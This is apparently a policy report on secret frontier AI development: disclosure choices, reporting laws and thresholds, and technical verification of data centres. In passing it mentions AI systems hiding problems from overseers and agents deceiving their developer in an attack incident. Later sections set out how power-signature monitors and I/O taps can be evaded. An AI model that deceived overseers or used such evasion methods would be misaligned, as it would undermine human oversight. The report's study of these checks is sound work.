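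OpenAI mentions both the rumour and the sudden improvement in its model as reasons for the effort. A company with a much stronger mathematical model would probably have tried it on famous problems eventually, so the rumour may have changed only the date. OpenAI says it kept its usual safeguards, and skipping them would probably not have helped much with a proof, so the episode is not evidence that news makes developers careless.

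### The cryptography disclosure

In July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks on cryptographic algorithms that its researchers had found with help from Mythos Preview. Neither attack affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The companies took a very different approach to the weaknesses mentioned in their joint statement of December 5, because those were in cryptography that protects the internet.

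*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports on conversations that began in the summer and stayed secret for months. In them, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and a federal AI testing centre that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The government then asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies did.

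*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a similar account from the *New York Times*, in which the NSA also asked the two companies to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. On December 8 the NSA pushed back on the reports and said it isn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The joint statement mentions no pause.

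This looks like Ding's confidential channel in practice, and it seems to have helped defenders. The NSA publicly urged organisations to move to newer encryption standards on December 2, before the companies had said anything. A warning from an agency can also hide which developer made the discovery, but this worked only partly here, as rumours soon circulated that Anthropic had broken a major cipher. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their move to the new standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

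In Ding's model, though, the people who receive a confidential report only act on it. In practice, a government can also ask the developer to stop its work, and a developer that expects such a request has less reason to report through any channel. If that expectation halved the value of reporting, laboratories in the model would report half as often.

Silence also didn't give either company sole possession of the discovery, since both made it separately. In their statement, they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same things. The separate discoveries give this some support, but two of the world's best-funded AI companies are a poor guide to what a weaker developer could do. Because the companies are withholding the dates, outsiders can't tell whether either had heard about the other's progress and worked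 faster as a result.

### What secrecy could buy

Bostrom argued in 2017 that openness could make the last stage of a race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their compute and data, so more of them will be near the front. If the leader needs six months to build and test a way of controlling its system, it can do this work and still be first with a nine-month lead, but not with a three-month lead. A leader might also need to accept a handicap, such as using a safe version of its system that runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Bostrom thought that in a large enough field, at least one team would be willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

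Secrecy can also prevent misuse. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers could have used it to search for the same flaws as the Glasswing partners. But total secrecy would not have helped the partners. The benefit came from telling defenders first, which supports selective disclosure much more than silence.

The argument about leads also has a gap, because a developer can spend its extra months on anything. If the leaders of a secret project spent them building stronger systems, as Kokotajlo expects in the AI Futures Project essay, outsiders could not object because they would not know the project had a lead.

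### Who checks, and who decides

Kokotajlo used to think openness about general AI was bad for humanity. He feared it would lead to an intense race, which somebody would win by cutting corners on safety or using AI aggressively to seize power. He changed his mind partly because he now expects that even if a developer stays silent, rivals will race as fast as they can and China will find out. He also says he had thought about openness too simplistically and hadn't taken the concentration of power seriously enough.

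The claim about rivals is the most doubtful. OpenAI redirected thousands of agents after hearing a rumour, so even a developer already working as hard as it can may change what it works on. The point about China is stronger, at least against the claim that a company must keep a breakthrough secret from its own country's citizens for national security. It applies less to rival companies, which don't have China's spies.

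His main worry about safety is that in a secret project only a few dozen people, working in a hurry, would check whether the newest systems are trustworthy, and some failures might lead a system to hide the problem from them. Bostrom gave another reason to involve outsiders, which is that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability because they get less objective feedback about it. He also thought outsiders might be more willing to work on safety, since everyone shares the benefit, while insiders have stronger selfish reasons to work on performance.

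Outsiders can see very little even at AI companies that cooperate with them, and they would see less at a secretive one. An evaluator at METR, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes a months-long study of the risk that AI companies could lose control of their systems. METR had to show in advance that each question bore on that risk, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and press staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact them. For months only a small group within METR could discuss everything it had learned, and new considerations came up once more people could join.

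To get more people checking, Kokotajlo suggests that companies give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model they use internally. He estimates that this and similar measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. Ten thousand people is roughly 300 times a few dozen, so his range is reasonable as a count of people. Useful work would probably increase by less, because many of the outsiders would have other jobs and know less about the models.

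The argument about power applies even if the superhuman AI is safe and does exactly what the few people in charge want. Kokotajlo thinks even well-meaning people might be tempted to keep control, for instance because they could face trial for reckless decisions they made earlier. Telling the president wouldn't solve this, since it might just add the president to the group.

The cryptography episode is a mild example of how this could look. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a "secret regulatory regime", but he also calls the government's handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive. He may well be right, but the public can't judge because it doesn't know which models the government stopped or why.

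Openness has political risks too. Bostrom thought it would reduce the chance that a small group takes control of the future, but also the chance that any authority could coordinate the whole world. If some future technology makes attack much easier than defence, a world with many independent powers might not survive it. He was also unsure who would gain from open algorithms. Where compute is the bottleneck, as it now largely is, sharing algorithms favours those who can afford the most chips, such as large companies and governments.

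### Publishing some things and not others

Much of the disagreement becomes smaller when people say what they want developers to publish.

| What a developer publishes | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone can study the model and build on it | Anyone can misuse it or remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it |
| Methods | Outsiders can look for flaws in how the developer trains its systems | Rivals and covert projects get the research for nothing |
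| Capabilities | Governments and the public can prepare | Rivals learn what is possible and may speed up |
| Safety arguments | Outsiders can find mistakes in them | They may reveal capabilities or methods |

Kokotajlo wants the public to know what the newest systems can do, and scientists to be able to criticise the safety case, the developer's argument that a system is safe enough. He would still keep the weights from terrorists. The METR evaluator would open up research methods too, so that outsiders wouldn't need to know in advance which details matter. But they admit that this would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and much of America's lead over China, and they expect the world to settle for more limited openness.

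Bostrom thought the right policy on sharing methods might change over time. Ideas that a developer publishes long before general AI arrives would have spread by then even if the developer had kept them secret, so early openness does little to make the final race closer. A developer could share its methods at first and keep them secret later, but its early openness would then be worthless as a promise to share the benefits, because everyone would know it could stop.

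He thought that openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may intensify the race. He called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't spill over too much into other forms of openness. Ding's model is about this spillover. A proof that a system is dangerous suggests that its developer is ahead, and a detailed safety case would usually reveal more than a bare warning, because it has to describe what the system can do.

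Safety arguments can still be worth publishing. Kokotajlo replies that they would mostly tell China things it already knows or can't use to go faster. A developer can also publish only part of the material, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in December. They told the public that the weaknesses exist and what to do about them, but shared the methods only with a restricted group. Organisations can use the public information to protect themselves, and attackers learn little from it. But without the methods, independent cryptographers can't check the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat.

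## Duties to report training runs and internal models

The law can limit a developer's freedom to stay silent. In late 2026, the European Union and California had reporting duties in force, and New York and Illinois had passed laws that take effect in January 2027. Most of these duties concern the risks of a model that already exists. Only the European law requires notice of a particular training run, and it may not apply to a model that its developer never sells.

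### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that level or of knowing that it will. Developers plan large runs well ahead, so many will know before they start. If the Commission learns of an unreported model, it can designate it as posing systemic risk. But the act regulates companies that put models on the European market, and its preamble suggests that purely internal use may not count as doing so. A developer that trained general AI only for its own research could therefore argue that it had no duty to report it.

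A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to comply with the act. Signatories agree to send the Commission a safety report on each systemic-risk model around the time it goes on sale. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, the code also covers internal use, as the California and New York laws do. All three require developers to plan for the risks of using their own models and to report on their safeguards and any remaining risk.

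California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It does not require developers to announce training runs (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer has to publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to others. If its revenue is above $500 million a year, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The office would therefore learn of a hidden model only through its developer's risk summaries.

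New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amended version, under which a developer can leave the quarterly schedule only if the state's Department of Financial Services agrees. A large developer must also file a statement before it develops a frontier model in the state, identifying the company, its owners and its contacts, but not the model.

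Both states also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both define the term narrowly. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a spy could copy a frontier model without the developer having to report it. An attack like the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, if it hurt nobody and did limited damage, would probably count only if the agents had deceived their developer in a way that showed a much higher risk of catastrophe.

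The American rule that came closest to requiring early notice no longer exists. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to tell the Commerce Department about current and planned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Owners of any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report its location and size. A cluster that fast would need about 50,000 H100s at their rated 8-bit speed, or 100,000 at 16-bit. A draft rule of September 2024 would have made developers report runs they planned to start within six months, but the department never finished it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) mentions other Biden-era AI directives that he also revoked.

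| | Trigger | When the developer reports | To whom | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of knowing it will | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, and $500 million in revenue for internal use | Every three months, on risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | In force |
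| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus a company statement before development | Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Starts January 2027 |
| US order of 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or a large cluster | Before and during training | Commerce Department | None in the order itself | Revoked January 2025 |

For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. A million dollars is tiny compared with the value of a few months' secret lead, so California's law depends mostly on companies not wanting to be caught breaking it.

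The state laws may not last. Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) reports that a Justice Department task force targets California's AI laws. In Congress, a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI model development for three years, though Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that nobody has formally introduced it. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. Much of SB 53 could therefore not apply to a secret project that a company ran for the federal government.

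### How long it takes to reach a threshold

The compute used in a training run is roughly

number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time,

where utilisation is the share of its rated speed that a chip actually achieves. An H100 is rated at about 1.98×10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them perform about 7.9×10¹⁹ operations per second, or 6.8×10²⁴ per day, so they pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about 15 days. Many developers train at 16-bit precision, which is half as fast, and then it takes about 29 days. The table shows how this changes with the size of the cluster.

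| Cluster (40% utilisation) | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 H100s, 8-bit | 29 days | 292 days |
| 100,000 H100s, 16-bit | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 H100s, 8-bit | 1.5 days | 15 days |
| 1.4 million H100-equivalents, 8-bit | 2.5 hours | 25 hours |

The last row shows the size Epoch AI projected for the leading site of 2026. If a developer there notified the Commission two weeks after passing 10²⁵ FLOP, it could by then have used 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP, or 130 times the threshold. It therefore matters that the EU's deadline can also start earlier, when the developer knows it will pass the threshold.

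Lawmakers chose these thresholds when very few models exceeded them. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10²⁶. They forecast 165 models above the lower threshold by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above the higher one (45 to 148). Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

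A regulator with 200 models to watch might miss the one that matters. Kumar and Manning suggest a relative threshold that covers only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They expect this to catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year, with little change through 2028. But a developer can't tell whether the rule applies to it without knowing the size of the largest run, which may be secret. If the leader hides a run of 10²⁸ FLOP and everyone else thinks the record is 3×10²⁷, the regulator will set the threshold at less than a third of its proper level. It would then follow more models than it needed to, which is the safer mistake, but nothing would alert it to the hidden run.

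Both forecasts also leave out unannounced models. Epoch AI's projections count DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, so a law could cover considerably more systems than they project.

### What a compute threshold misses

Reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without new pretraining. California's law counts this compute toward the model's total, but this often has no effect because the model has already passed the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the developer then spends six months making the model much better at AI research, the threshold triggers no new report. The developer might mention the improvement in its quarterly summary if it had assessed the risk.

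Distillation can keep a capable model below a compute threshold. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the EU's guidelines address this by counting the original model's compute towards the distilled version. This works when a company distils its own model, but a company that secretly distils a competitor's model doesn't know how much compute the competitor used, and asking could expose the distillation.

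A developer could also stay below a reporting threshold by dividing its work among several models. Ten models trained with 9×10²⁵ FLOP each would use nine times California's threshold in total, but none would reach it. Ten specialised models might together do much of what one large model can. Whether they could match general AI is less clear, since developers keep building very large single models even though these are harder to train. The many small experiments that lead to better algorithms also stay below any threshold, and they may be the most important part of a secret project.

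Better algorithms will weaken any fixed threshold. If they kept improving 3.5-fold a year, even for small runs, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 2.9×10²⁵ in a year and 8×10²⁴ in two, which is below even the EU's threshold.

A developer can get more out of a finished model without further training by giving it better tools, letting it think for longer or running many more copies. For example, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, and running that many copies adds nothing to a model's training compute. Compute thresholds are still useful for deciding which companies to watch, because a developer can calculate in advance whether it will pass one, but they are a poor way to decide when to worry about a company already above them.

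### Reporting when a model reaches a set score

A law could instead require companies to report when an internal model reaches a certain score on agreed tests. Daniel Kokotajlo suggests in the essay on secret training that companies promise to publish their best internal results on all the important measures once a model passes such a score. He also wants their chief executives to say publicly that training general AI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and to promise not to do it.

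The choice of test matters a lot, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed in late 2026. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

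Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*th word that actually comes next, its perplexity over *N* words is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to 1/5, its perplexity falls to 5. (In practice, developers count pieces of words rather than whole words.) A developer can measure perplexity with little extra computation throughout the first stage of training, so a limit on it could trigger a report weeks before the model is finished.

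Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. If developers had to stop and show their safeguards at a perplexity of 5, for example, a company could end the first stage of training at 5.1 and put all its remaining chips into reinforcement learning, which no longer trains the model to predict text. The model might become very good at hacking without ever reaching 5.

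Perplexity is easy to game partly because a company facing a limit wants a bad score. The company could raise its model's perplexity by making the model spread its probabilities more evenly over the possible words, without changing its first choice. Outside testers with full access could probably undo this, but they would find it harder to correct for abilities that perplexity doesn't measure.

Other measures also have problems. At the rates measured on the TasteVal benchmark, a duty to report at four times today's level would apply in six months if based on the compute multiplier, but in about 29 months if based on the quality of final results. A sensible law would probably use several measures and let a regulator change them, since a company could aim to stay just below the threshold on any single measure.

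### Who else could report

All these rules depend on developers reporting truthfully. Staff could expose a false report, and California protects those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on any investigation. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway.

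This protection may not cover an engineer on the team training a secret general AI, though general labour law lets employees who don't qualify report violations. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who is eligible. Contractors lost their protection, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. The new section also doesn't cover talking to journalists. An employee who knows only that the company has built general AI and told nobody might have nothing to report, because keeping a capability secret is not in itself illegal. However, a state Attorney General is a useful person to report to in Kokotajlo's scenario, where the president already knows the secret and regards whistleblowers as traitors.

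Cloud companies could report too. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers check the identity of foreign customers and tell the government when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished this rule either when the 2023 order ended. A provider can notice a large run without seeing the customer's code. At the speed and utilisation used above, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 35 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour that would cost $70 million, which is more than most customers spend.

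Customer checks would give a regulator a second source of information about what OpenAI and Anthropic are doing, since other companies own nearly all the chips they use. The checks would reveal much less about Google, which is its own cloud provider. A customer could also hide a project by using front companies, as chip smugglers do, or by splitting it among several providers, although a single training run is hard to spread across data centres owned by different firms.

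Outside assessors can examine the models themselves. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. But the audits begin only in January 2028, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). That is a long wait at today's pace of development, and an annual audit could miss a model that a company trained, used and replaced within the year. California has created a voluntary scheme for government-approved auditors. In September 2026 its governor asked state agencies for recommendations by November on mandatory checks and on auditors embedded inside companies.

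An embedded assessor, of the kind Anthropic has promised to accept, could notice a new model within days. How much this helps outsiders depends on the assessor's contract. If the assessor can see everything but can publish only what the company approves, the public still relies on the company for information. The assessor could warn a regulator if it had a duty to report certain findings without asking the company first.

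### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. The accord had no deadlines at first. In December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a plan for technical safety controls by December 31. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

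None of these commitments requires a company to tell anyone about a training run or an internal model. They are voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." "Police yourselves" is a little harsh, since the auditors come from outside the company, but a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor.

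The government gets some information through separate agreements. According to EY, several leading developers agreed in May 2026 to let a federal testing centre see frontier models before release, and a later executive order made this kind of voluntary review official policy. Such a review can reveal a model that is about to go on sale, but a developer that never intends to sell its best model has no release date to trigger one.

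The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Like the accord, it leaves a company free to keep a new capability secret as long as nothing goes visibly wrong.

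### Confidential and public reports

California's Office of Emergency Services must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The office may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the act does not expressly allow it to share the summaries. Each year the office will publish anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed, so the public might learn that three incidents happened but not which companies were involved.

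*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the general approach as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing too fast for detailed rules. Confidentiality probably makes developers more candid, and it keeps rivals from learning of a breakthrough, which is the advantage of the private channel in Ding's model. But if a developer told an emergency office that its new model was doing most of the company's research, a handful of officials would have to recognise how important that was, and they could not easily ask outside experts.

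Kokotajlo wants public reports for this reason, and would let employees criticise their company's safety case online without approval. AI Futures Project acknowledges that this would give some bad actors information sooner, but thinks company leaders and officials tend to exaggerate the harm. A workable compromise might be to publish a model's scores and the date when staff began using it, and give the regulator the details in private. Rivals would learn roughly how far ahead the developer was, but would get no help in catching up.

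### How much warning each report gives

Suppose the first stage of a training run takes 100 days, and reinforcement learning and testing take another 30. Staff then start using the model, and the company announces it six weeks later, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The table compares five points at which the developer might have to report.

| When the developer reports | Warning before staff use the model | Warning before the public announcement | What it can report |
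|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before training | 144 days | 186 days | Planned compute and location |
| Two weeks after passing 10²⁵ FLOP on the first day | 116 days | 158 days | Compute so far, early results |
| Halfway through the first stage | 80 days | 122 days | Scores of an unfinished model |
| The day before internal use | 1 day | 43 days | Full test results |
| In the next quarterly summary, on average | None | None | Risks found during actual use |

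The last row assumes that the reporting dates are unrelated to the model's progress. On average, the next summary is then due about 45 days after staff start using the model, three days after the announcement. If a model stays internal for six weeks, there is only a 46% chance that a summary falls due before the public hears of it. California's schedule is much more useful if a model stays hidden for six months, because at least one summary would fall due in that time.

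Earlier reports give a regulator more time to act but less information about what the model can do. Nobody can tell in advance whether a run of 3×10²⁷ FLOP will produce general AI or a slightly better chatbot, though most such runs will produce only a better chatbot. But if Kumar and Manning are right, only about 15 models a year use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run, so a regulator would have time to ask about each one. It could then require test results at set points during training, and again before staff use the model widely.

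That last report would be the most informative, but it would give outsiders only as much warning as the developer has to wait before going ahead. Anthropic's internal review of Mythos Preview lasted 24 hours. If a law required 30 days between the report and wide internal use, outsiders would have a month to respond, and the developer would lose a month in the race. Developers would accept this more readily if their rivals had to wait too, but no state can impose the same delay on a developer in China.

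## Checking what declared data centres are doing

An operator can file a false report, so an inspector needs other evidence. Suppose an operator declares that a data centre with 100,000 H100s spent the month answering customers' questions. The inspector has to confirm both that the chips did this work and that they did nothing else, such as train an unreported model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides the problem in much the same way and adds the task of ruling out hidden data centres.

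### Counting the chips and checking where they are

Inspectors can start by visiting the data centre, counting the chips, sealing the servers and installing cameras that would show anyone removing equipment. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think countries could do this immediately if they allowed each other access. A count shows how much computing the site could do, but not what it did. Inspectors also need something to check the count against, such as the import records in the Megaspeed case.

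Chips could also prove roughly where they are, which would save inspectors some visits. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can make a chip seem further away than it is, but it can't seem closer. Several servers together can show that a chip has moved to another continent, though probably not that it has moved across town.

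This fails if someone copies the key out of the chip, because another machine in the right place can then respond as if it were that chip. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* says current chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from copying the key.

### Re-running a sample of the work

To learn what the chips did, inspectors can test the operator's own log. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by the researcher Naci Cankaya, describes one way to do this:

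1. Devices called network taps copy the data that enters and leaves a group of chips.
2. The taps turn the data into hashes, short codes that would change if anyone altered the data but don't reveal what it says. Only the hashes go to the inspector.
3. The operator keeps the data itself, along with a log of which job each part belongs to.
4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The operator has to put the matching data into an isolated group of computers inside the data centre.
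5. These computers repeat the declared job and report whether they get the same result.

The operator hands over the hashes before it knows which ones the inspector will pick, so it can't rewrite the log afterwards.

The inspector needs to re-run surprisingly few jobs. If a fraction *f* of the logged jobs is false and the inspector re-runs *k* logged jobs, the chance of catching at least one false job is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

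| Jobs re-run | Chance of detection if 1% are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Practically 100% | 95% |

These figures are the same for a site that runs a million jobs a day and one that runs a billion. The chance of detection also grows over time, so an inspector who re-ran 300 jobs a day would have a 95% chance of catching even a 0.1% violation within ten days.

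The formula assumes that the inspector picks at random, that the log is complete and that re-running a false job always exposes it. The second assumption is the most doubtful, because a training run that is missing from the log can't be picked.

Inspectors' chance of finding a false declaration also depends on whether they sample jobs or chip-hours. If one job in 10,000 is falsely declared but that job used 1% of the chips' time, a random sample of 300 jobs has a 3% chance of including it. Randomly sampling 300 chip-hours instead raises the chance to 95%.

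### When an honest job doesn't match

Re-running a job can give a slightly different result even if the operator is honest. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and chips working in parallel don't always add in the same order. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that a mismatch between two runs of the same training therefore proves nothing.

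Cankaya's draft argues that inspectors can repeat inference (running a finished model) exactly, but the operator would have to record details such as the chip type, the software versions and how many requests the chips handled together. A reader who had doubted this accepted it for inference but not for training, where each step depends on all the earlier ones. *OVIG* (2026) proposes a way to check training that allows small differences, up to a limit set by experiment. This avoids many false alarms but may let some cheating go undetected.

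If 0.1% of honest jobs fail to match, an inspector who re-runs 300 jobs from an honest operator has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. Another commenter on the draft warns that a cheater could hide among such alarms until inspectors learned to ignore them. Larger samples help. In 3,000 re-runs, an honest operator would have about 3 mismatches, and one that falsified 1% of its jobs would have about 33. But an operator that falsified only 0.1% would have about 6, which an inspector could easily mistake for bad luck.

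### Whose computers do the checking?

The operator may fear that the inspector's computers will be used to steal its model, while the inspector may fear that the operator's computers will produce false reports. A chip that both sides trust would solve this, but it seems very hard to make. Cankaya points out that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rivals both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

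The draft instead uses at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, and releases a result only if all the sets produce the same one. Splitters in the optical cables let both sides watch everything that leaves. These splitters are simple pieces of glass that either side can inspect.

Zero-knowledge proofs might make the shared computers unnecessary. Such a proof shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs. Producing one for a single pass through a fairly small model (13 billion parameters) takes about 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip. This is extremely slow, but inspectors need proofs only for a sample of jobs. By the draft's figures, 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 jobs a day, enough to show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.028% of jobs were falsely reported. For a model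 100 times larger, the draft estimates that the same guarantee would need ten times as many chips. These figures are for inference, and *OVIG* describes proofs for routine large-scale training as still costly and hard to use.

### What can still get out

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps only on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The taps would not directly stop a secret training run, but they would make it hard to get the results out, because the operator would have to explain the extra outgoing data. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

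MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) points out that taps work only if they intercept all or almost all communication. An operator might try to send data past them by radio or through the power lines. According to Cankaya's draft, keeping such leaks below kilobits per second is much more realistic than stopping them completely. At one kilobit per second, a model with a trillion parameters, stored as 8-bit numbers, would take about 250 years to send, but a page of text would take about 16 seconds. So the taps could keep a secret model inside the data centre but not the research ideas it produced, which might be worth more to a developer with a hidden general AI.

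### Recognising training by its power use

A power meter gives inspectors evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's log. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with it.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a power meter on a whole facility could detect training runs. When the operator did not try to hide them, the method detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

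They then tried eight ways of hiding the training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, though, the method still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small experiments, training this way also took 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result, so a one-month run would take about two to four months on the same chips.

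The false-alarm rate was 0.1% per site per day, so an agency watching 200 sites would get a false alarm about every five days, which seems manageable. But the power data were simulated, and the meter detects a regular cycle rather than training, so other work with a similar cycle could trigger a false alarm.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip with a sensor clamped to its power cable. In earlier work, Gargiulo and Kulp, and separately Rahman and Tajdari, had used labelled examples to teach software to recognise training. The software was right 97% to 98% of the time, but some disguises missing from those examples cut detection to as little as 43%. Kimpson instead gave software only recordings of permitted work and had it flag anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training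 hidden among customer requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

At a rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, sensors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore single alarms and look for alarms from many chips at once. This might work for a large training run, though nobody has tested it at that scale.

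The method also depends on recordings that contain only the permitted work. When Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to roughly half an hour of the recordings that set the alarm level, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore need to control what the chips do during these recordings.

Both of Kimpson's studies look for the steps that change a model's internal numbers. In reinforcement learning, a model may spend most of its time attempting tasks, which looks much like answering customers, so a power meter could miss much of the later training. Scher and Thiergart also concentrate on the first stage of training, but say that countries may eventually have to cover later training and inference.

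### Limiting the links between chips

Inspectors could also make a large training run impractical by limiting the links between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange a lot of data, while a group of chips that runs a model for customers needs to send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing fast links within a group of, for example, 128 chips but only very slow links out of it.

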